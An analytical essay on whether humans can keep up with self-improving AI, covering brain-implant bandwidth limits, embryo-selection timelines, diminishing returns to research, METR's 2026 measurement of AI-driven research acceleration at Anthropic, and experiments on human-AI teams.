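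*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a 2021 system that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and a 2023 system that decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. A group in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute the same year. Both speech systems got about a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Davis, got over 97% of words right for a man with the nerve disease ALS, at about 32 words a minute. For comparison, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, and a comfortable speed for spoken instruction is about 160. These systems can transform life for someone who can't speak, but they wouldn't help people communicate faster than they already can by speaking.

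Companies are testing their implants mainly as medical devices. By early 2026 Neuralink had about 20 people in its trials, most of whom used the implant to control computers. Paradromics had permission from US regulators for a first trial in people who have lost their speech. Synchron places its electrodes in a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but gives a coarser signal. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It was still at the research stage, and planned to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. None of the four had shown that its device makes a healthy person think or work faster.

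More electrodes would help, but perhaps not in proportion to their number. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes how many neural signals an interface can record, how much a program can decode from them, and how much the user means to express. A word active in someone's language system may be only one of several candidates, and a person may prepare a movement and then cancel it. As the interface picks up more of this activity, the user has more to confirm or reject. Jiang expects better decoding to bring gains that diminish over time, but says the size of any faster stream of thought is still an open empirical question.

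Transferring skills into the brain looks harder still. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the feedback from her fingers and years of corrected errors, so Jiang argues that copying her brain activity into somebody else would not produce a pianist. He leaves open whether an interface could transfer purely factual knowledge, but Bostrom doubted even that. According to *SRG 4*, he argued that each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format for copying them. He also thought that it would be hard to improve on eyes and ears for getting information into the brain, and that the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

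### What the 10-bit estimate shows

Zheng and Meister quantify one such bottleneck, counting only differences in behaviour that matter to the task. In typing, for example, how hard the typist presses each key doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. An expert typist presses about 10 keys a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, the amount needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second.

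The limit doesn't seem to come from slow fingers, because perception alone is also slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then solve it from memory while blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a world-record holder took in one of them in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Memorising the order of a pack of cards gives about 18 bits a second. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so nearly all of that information has no effect on what people do.

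Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, no matter how many electrodes it had, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

The paper gives a round number, but the rates in its table range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as many as 50 for recognising objects. A fast link might therefore be several times as fast as typing. That would be useful, but a phone call already provides much of the benefit, and the gain is far short of the thousandfold improvement that talk of a "bandwidth problem" implies.

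Some critics think the measure leaves too much out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, whom Zimmer (2024) interviewed for the *New York Times*, says it ignores the unconscious control that keeps a person upright and walking, though he accepts the estimate for conscious tasks. Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in the question, argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a slow stream of decisions may still take a detailed recording to extract, just as a traffic camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. He adds that people want more from an interface than efficient decisions, since telling a robot to play golf isn't the same as playing. These points support building better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that implants would make a researcher's decisions much faster.

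How much a faster link would speed up research depends on how much time people spend communicating. In the earlier example of a 2.8-day research cycle, people spend 2 days on judgement. If typing and speaking take up a tenth of that time, a perfect link would save only 0.2 days, while doubling the speed of the judgement itself would save a day.

The estimate is therefore good evidence against higher bandwidth as the main way for people to keep up, but it has little bearing on other kinds of enhancement. An important idea may take months of thought but only a few bits to express. A person who had better ideas at the same 10 bits a second could be a far better researcher, and genetic selection aims at that kind of improvement. The most valuable enhancement might be the ability to think about several things at once, but Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why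 people can't. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the brain's speed limit.

AI can also let people do more with each bit they communicate, without surgery. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed woman who says "sip beer" to a robot that works out the movements. A researcher benefits in the same way by telling a model in one sentence to repeat an experiment on new data.

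### Decades against months

A participant in *SRG 4* restates Good's argument with people in place of machines, so that ultraintelligent people produce still better people. This version has the same weakness as the original and a much longer delay.

If a couple choose an embryo in 2027, their child will be born in 2028 and, with an ordinary education, could finish a doctorate in about 2055. If a new generation of AI arrives every six months, 56 generations will have come out by then.

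Burtsev's limit on the growth of an extra gain, (ln *R*)/*τ*, shows how much the delay matters. If each enhanced generation were twice as good as the last at enhancing the next, *R* would be 2, far more than anyone projects for choosing among embryos. Even then, with a delay of 28 years, an extra gain in human ability would take at least 28 years to double, compared with at least 1.9 years in the earlier example of an AI loop.

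AI might speed up the biological research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. But faster laboratory work wouldn't shorten the time children take to grow up. Suppose iterated embryo selection needs ten years of laboratory work, two and a half years for five rounds of selection and 28 years before the children are researchers. Making the laboratory work ten times faster would save nine of the roughly 40 years.

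Treatments for adults would benefit more from the same speed-up. If a new implant or gene therapy needs five years of laboratory work and four of trials, the total would fall from nine years to four and a half. Trials would then take up most of the time, because some harms take years to appear. Nobody has yet shown that any such method can greatly raise intelligence in a healthy adult, so the actual timeline is a guess.

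AI that can do a decade of biology in a year could probably also speed up AI research, where experiments may take only hours or weeks. So AI-assisted biology would shorten the wait for human enhancement, but humans would still improve more slowly than AI unless something held AI back.

That makes the plan to halt AI more coherent than the plan to merge, at least on timing, but a halt would have to last until about 2055 for selected embryos and into the 2060s for iterated selection. Its supporters could shorten the wait by allowing AI that is useful only for biology, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can't design its own successor. The treaty would then need a workable way to distinguish such systems from general ones, and governments would have to keep to it for decades without the benefits of general AI.

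### Safety, access and pressure to take part

Choosing among existing embryos doesn't alter any DNA, so it avoids the accidental mutations that gene editing can cause. It can still do harm if genes that raise the chosen trait also raise the risk of a disease. Gwern therefore recommends scoring embryos on many traits together, and expects this to bring larger benefits than selecting on intelligence alone. Iterated selection is riskier because it would produce people with combinations of genes far outside anything doctors have seen, and it would take decades to learn how the first of them fared.

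Implants require surgery and then years of support. In 2024, many of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within weeks. The company adjusted its software and he regained control of his cursor, but patients can't count on an implant's maker staying in business. Zheng and Meister point out that the main makers of one kind of retinal implant went out of business and left people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Someone whose job depended on a brain implant would risk losing their livelihood if its maker closed.

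Access could be very unequal. Gwern expects that if today's IVF patients alone could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation, which fits Vinge's fear of an amplified elite. Advocates reply that the price of new technology falls, and Shulman and Bostrom note that many families could share the fixed cost of iterated selection. But sharing embryos would make children less closely related to the parents who raise them, and many people would refuse this. Attitudes can change, as they did with IVF, which the American public generally opposed until the first IVF baby was born and then came to favour.

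The history of eugenics also makes many people wary of any attempt to breed for intelligence. *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* replies that past abuses were coercive, whereas parents would now choose freely, and that banning the technology would itself be coercive. That answers the objection to state coercion, but the child has no say, and parents can feel forced even without a law. If most of a child's classmates had enhanced genes, parents might feel that refusing would put their own child at a disadvantage. Adults could face similar pressure if a laboratory hired only people with implants.

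A halt to AI would end the race between AI laboratories but not a race between governments to enhance human minds. A government that expected a rival to raise thousands of enhanced scientists would have a strong reason to start its own programme before anyone knew how the first enhanced children had turned out.

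## The case that the loop runs down, and the measured speed-up

Merging with AI and halting it are both responses to machines that become far more capable than people. Sceptics doubt the loop is strong enough to produce such machines soon. They accept that AI helps researchers, but expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, and don't expect AI's help to grow fast enough to compensate.

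### How much harder ideas get to find

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the pace of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. They also estimated that research effort across the United States economy must double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

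The chip industry needed all that extra effort despite its own feedback loop, and a sceptic can expect the same of AI.

But the outcome depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, or about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort going into chips, progress would have accelerated sharply. It held steady because faster computers added far less than that to chip designers' effective research effort.

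The loop looks harder to sustain in the economy as a whole than in chips. Income per person, growing at 2% a year, rises by about 30% in the 13 years it takes research effort to double, which is well under half a doubling. If research effort only kept pace with income, the loop would run down. Eth and Davidson give a range of 0.5 to 2 for roughly the same ratio in AI software, measured as doublings of output per doubling of effort. That range falls between the ratios for chips and the whole economy.

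### Weak links and waiting for experiments

Charles Jones, one of the four economists, has a second argument, about weak links. These are tasks that are hard to speed up and that the rest of the work depends on, like human judgement in the 10-day research cycle. Suppose a piece of research consists of ten tasks that each take a day. If AI makes one of them instantaneous, the research takes nine days and goes 11% faster. If AI does this for five tasks, the pace doubles. If it does this for nine, the pace is ten times the original, and it can't rise further while the tenth task still takes a day.

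Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating the first five doubles the pace, and automating the ninth alone doubles it again. A laboratory could therefore hand most of its work to AI and see only a modest speed-up, as sceptics expect, but then see a very large one soon afterwards if the remaining tasks turn out to be automatable.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied this idea to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their model predicts faster growth from automation, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040, and about 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Most of that economy changes much more slowly than an AI laboratory, so the forecast is weak evidence of how fast AI research itself could go.

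Experiments are the obvious candidate for a bottleneck in AI research. Researchers have to test a new training method on a model, which takes chips and time whether a person or an AI had the idea. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose the two are equally important, and AI multiplies the thinking by ten while the supply of chips stays the same. If thinking can replace experiments fairly easily, so that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of thinking times experiments, research goes about 3.2 times as fast. If it can't, and research time is split evenly between thinking and waiting for results, research goes only about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking could at most double the pace.

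Economists don't know which case is closer to the truth. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the relationship using data from four leading AI companies. One version of their model implied that thinking easily replaces computing power, while another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that it hardly replaces it at all.

### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, estimated in a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, his estimate puts the current strength between 0.1 and 0.2, while Cunningham and colleagues' loose calibration gives a little under 0.6. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

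He does expect superhuman AI in fields where a machine can check its own answers, such as chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. He also expects AI to improve itself without people at some point. But he doubts that returns will stop diminishing, which he thinks would take a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam's best evidence is how little AI systems do alone in real research. In September, OpenAI published figures on how often its models finished its researchers' tasks, with and without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam reads the data as showing that the models succeed 80% of the time when tasks are about 15 minutes long, and that they did no better in July than their average for January to July. On METR's benchmark, which uses tidier programming tasks, he expects comparable models to reach 80%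 on tasks of around four hours, 16 times as long.

In November, Naam returned to the subject with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% length at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible tasks and broken tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

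These figures come from real work rather than benchmarks, but they have a weakness as a measure of progress because researchers choose which tasks to give the model. If researchers hand over harder 15-minute tasks as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat. A model that needs guidance every 15 minutes may also speed up a researcher a great deal. The figures are therefore strong evidence against AI improving itself alone in 2026, but weaker evidence against a strong loop that includes people.

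### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until November 2026, both sides argued largely from public benchmarks and what companies chose to disclose. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

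In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the access Anthropic gave to outside investigators. They received test scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing power used in each area of training, and records of how the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms had changed. They also saw headcounts, staff surveys and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. They held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic employees who specialise in measuring the speed-up. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

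The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate draws on three models that the public had not seen. According to The Indian Express, they finished training between July and October. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of tests and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a result close to a doubling.

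METR's researchers attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though they are very uncertain about this estimate. They think other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

Most of that help still goes through people. Rodriguez's podcast episode about the assessment, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, quotes one researcher who described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would matter more soon. But according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If METR is right, the measured speed-up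 is mutual augmentation and not yet recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

The researchers also looked for the limits that sceptics predict, such as shortages of algorithmic ideas, computing power for training, computing power for experiments, or data. They found no sign that any of these would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. They aren't confident in this finding, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they got more information and might have changed again with another month of access.

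Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

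Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, although most of those who worked on the project settled on a doubling. The estimate could be too high if the index favours tasks that machines can check, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if METR gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

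KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access to their models and free use of them. Critics quoted in Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Their worry is fair, but in this case METR reached a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic had published about itself.

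### What the companies had said

Anthropic had been estimating its own speed-up for most of the year because its safety policy imposes duties that depend on it. Under the version in force since July 2026, the company crosses a threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In February Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support it. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic still rated the risk as low in August, but less confidently, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests.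 *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company believed at the time that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The estimates from August to November varied, with no steady rise:

| When | Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | less than 2 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's private figures, as METR calculated them | 1.97 |
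| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Autumn 2026 | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| November 2026 | METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |

A system card is the safety document a company publishes with a model. METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration overall. Strictly, 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the speed-up to within 2%.

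In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing for its initial public offering, the company said it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications. By then, McCandlish had promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis and new safety measures.

Anthropic also keeps an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its research AI does, not how fast the research goes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it does the work alone. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while Claude completes most of the task. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work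 had reached AL5.

Jones's ten tasks show why the index doesn't measure speed. Raising AI's share of the work from nothing to half could double the pace or barely change it, depending on how much of the time the remaining half takes. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. Naam's 15-minute figure comes from data in the same post. OpenAI's claim and Naam's figure can both be true, because OpenAI's definition allows for human help and Naam's measure excludes it. "Intern" seems a reasonable word for a system that can work on a problem for days as long as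 someone keeps checking on it. OpenAI's target date for a system that could do research with much less supervision is March 2028.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

A larger training run, as well as AI assistance, could have made Anthropic's scores rise faster. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that a jump in size tends to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump in the trend line, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

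In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes, the pseudonymous AI researcher nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's scores also started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's scores show a similar break about a year later, around the time capable coding agents arrived. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, and the timing of the coding agents was a coincidence.

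According to Rodriguez, METR replies that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, which weakens that reply. Persistence alone therefore doesn't suggest that AI is the cause, and METR has to rely on its other evidence, most of which Anthropic removed.

More spending may also explain part of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. Anthropic did have more to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, as fast-growing Anthropic became a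 larger part of the total. METR is confident only that faster growth in *training* compute didn't cause the acceleration, so spending on other things, such as experiments and staff, could still have contributed.

However, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris notes that the test scores were the main evidence METR was allowed to publish, but not its main reason for its conclusion. The redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the claim on public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced. So a real acceleration looks likely, and a substantial contribution from AI looks more likely than not, though readers have to take the 80% figure on trust.

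### Why staff report bigger gains than anyone measures

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview, about sixfold with Claude Mythos 5 a few months later, and about twelvefold with the best internal model in October. METR found a twofold speed-up for the company as a whole. Error probably explains part of that gap, but not all of it.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

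The slowdown result is out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR started a larger follow-up later that year and published early results in February 2026. Returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considered these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study, so it probably missed the work on which AI helped most. Researchers have therefore lost much of their ability to run the experiment that showed programmers misjudging how much AI speeds them up. Programmers may well still make that error. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February survey, it cited this difficulty in getting accurate answers, along with the small sample and the framing of the questions.

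AI also changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses a model to make a set of charts in one hour that would have taken her ten by hand. She may report a tenfold speed-up. But without AI she would never have made the charts, because they weren't worth ten hours to her. If they were worth two hours, she has gained one hour rather than the nine she seems to have saved.

A person may also be right about how much faster a task has become, while the effect on the company is much smaller. If a researcher does 60% of her old work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, she finishes in 45% of the time, which makes her about 2.2 times as fast overall. Her work must then wait for the same chips as everyone else's.

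Counts of code have a similar problem. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as a summary by Mentat points out. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to work out what the increase implies for a researcher's total output. He finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model gives a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about concise code is easy to doubt because models can easily write more lines than necessary.

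When Anthropic first published the fourfold figure, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what it would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as getting four hours of work from every technical employee for each hour they now put in. That would be an enormous gain, and the post's author said he would radically shorten his forecasts if he believed it.

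### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra thinks the twelvefold figure may be roughly right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates what speed-up in researchers' work could have produced METR's doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because they must supply all of the increase. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

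Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. She assumes the two matter equally and can replace each other fairly easily, as in the square-root case above. Doubling research output with no extra chips for experiments then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need more help to maintain it, so she raises the estimate to about tenfold. This is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic probably couldn't have matched that by hiring any number of people.

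This result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If research is instead strictly half thinking and half waiting for experiments, extra labour could at most double the speed at which algorithms improve. METR's central estimate would then be hard to explain unless AI also helps researchers get more out of each experiment. Either experiments limit progress less than strict sceptics think, or AI is responsible for less of the doubling than METR believes.

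Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A simplified version, with figures that Rodriguez also uses, shows how that could happen. Anthropic took 12 months to make two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If that progress doubles the pace again, the next two years' worth takes six months, the following one three months, and the one after that six weeks. If the doubling continues without end, all the periods after the first 12 months add up to another 12 months.

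The result depends on each equal step of progress doubling the pace. Suppose instead that the pace rises from 2 to 3, then to 3.5 and 3.75, with each increase half the size of the last. Two years' worth of progress then takes 12 months, 8 months, about 7 and about 6½, but never less than 6. AI would still advance very quickly by historical standards, but without an explosion.

Cotra reasons that if the help researchers get from AI stayed at tenfold, the pace would gradually fall back as ideas became harder to find. For the pace to keep rising, each generation of models would have to increase that help by more than the rising difficulty takes away. The reported jump from sixfold to twelvefold in a few months would be good evidence of this if it were reliable, but the figures come from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, which METR regards as very weak evidence. Cotra calls for far more and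 better data.

### What a doubling says about the loop

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose outside inputs, such as more chips and staff, deliver one unit of improvement every round, and each unit leads to half a unit more in the next round because better AI speeds up the research. The loop strength is 0.5, so the effect of any single improvement dies away. But the effects of successive improvements add up, and the pace settles at 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units per round. In general, a loop of strength *R* below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *R*).

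| Loop strength | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 | no limit |

A company whose pace has just doubled could be near the end of the middle row or near the start of the bottom one. If the pace has settled and AI caused all of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to loop strengths of about 0.23 to 0.67. If the pace hasn't settled, the strength could be higher, even above 1.

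This calculation is rough because it assumes that there was no feedback before, that outside inputs arrive steadily and that the index measures improvement on an even scale. It still casts doubt on Naam's estimate. A loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the pace by only 11% to 25%. If AI causes 80% of the extra progress that METR measured, it raises the pace by about 72%, which requires a loop strength of at least 0.4. Ord's reading of 1.4 would bring the implied strength much closer to Naam's estimate, particularly if something other than AI explains part of the speed-up.

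The new data count most strongly against the claim that AI's help with research is mostly an illusion, which was a reasonable reading of the 2025 trial. They also count against the idea that a shortage of chips or data is already holding back the leading laboratories, but less strongly because METR has doubts about its own search for bottlenecks.

The measured speed-up does little to weaken other parts of the sceptical case. METR's findings don't contradict Bloom and colleagues, since a faster pace uses up ideas sooner. Nobody has yet seen what the loop does without outside inputs. The speed-up applies to one company and to tasks with clear right answers, and Naam's evidence from messier work points to much slower gains. However, METR gives a reason to doubt that such tasks only overstate AI's progress, because scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much even as AI has begun to solve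 famous open problems. Salvaggio's prediction that AI systems fed only their own output will converge on a few ideas also remains untested at Anthropic, where people still choose the directions and experiments bring in new information.

The next few generations of models should be more informative than the doubling. If outside inputs keep growing at their present rate and Anthropic's progress in late 2027 is still about twice the old rate, the loop strength is probably well below 1. If progress has reached four or five times the old rate by then, a strength above 1 becomes the simpler explanation. Telling the two apart would require figures on spending, staff and experiments for each generation, and Anthropic removed most of those figures.

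## Does a person still add anything to a stronger AI

The doubling that METR measured suggests that researchers get more done with good AI than without it, but it doesn't show whether the AI would do just as well without the researchers. If it would, people could keep working in the cycle without adding anything to it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either alone. Augmentation is enough where the law requires a person to decide, since using the AI alone isn't an option. But if the AI is stronger than the person, only synergy shows that the person adds something.

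One set of experiments they describe shows how easily people can confuse the two. The researchers used the same set-up for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In another, identifying birds from photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI helped people with both tasks, but anyone who only wanted correct answers about the hotel reviews should have used the AI by itself.

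Narayanan describes the future as a race between people augmented by AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people can win it, because better AI also makes the augmented people better. The hotel reviews show that this improvement may not be enough. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in standard deviations so they could compare experiments that used different scales. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a substantial gain. The table compares the human-AI pairs with whichever partner did better alone.

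| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from a fixed set of options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is hard to explain by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks are easier to divide between a person and an AI. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI.

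How well a person and an AI did together depended most on which of them was better at the task alone. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust its answer.

Improving on an AI by overruling it gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI helps only if the AI was wrong. To improve on the AI's accuracy, a person must be right in more than half of the cases they overrule. Someone who picks those cases at random will be right 27% of the time if the AI is 73% accurate, but only 5% of the time if it is 95% accurate. The more accurate AI's errors are probably also harder to spot. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses similar quantities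 in its mathematical model of teams, including how much the partners' errors overlap and how well confidence tracks accuracy.

These experiments may understate what people add. They leave out tasks that neither the person nor the AI can do alone, which could include some of the most valuable research. Also, in nearly all of them, both partners worked on the whole task. Only three experiments assigned each partner a separate part in advance, and their average effect was slightly positive but too uncertain to rely on.

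### Newer models and misplaced trust

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the AI in these experiments was also classifier-style software from before today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI only, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone. That looks worse than the earlier shortfall of 0.23, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

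Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports dividing the work, though the experiments that divided it may also have differed in other ways. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The review included only peer-reviewed experiments, so the newest models are probably missing.

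A better AI can make a human-AI pair perform worse if the person trusts it too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

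*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project. If the AI improves and she judges its ability accurately, she spends less time on each project, finishes more of them and produces more overall. If she overrates the AI, she may cut her effort so much that total output falls. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

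Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week to check AI-written experiments. She spends four hours on each of ten, and eight are usable. With a better model, she could spend two hours on each of 20 and get 15 usable experiments. But she believes half an hour each is enough, so she checks 80 and misses so many faults that only six are usable, two fewer than with the weaker model.

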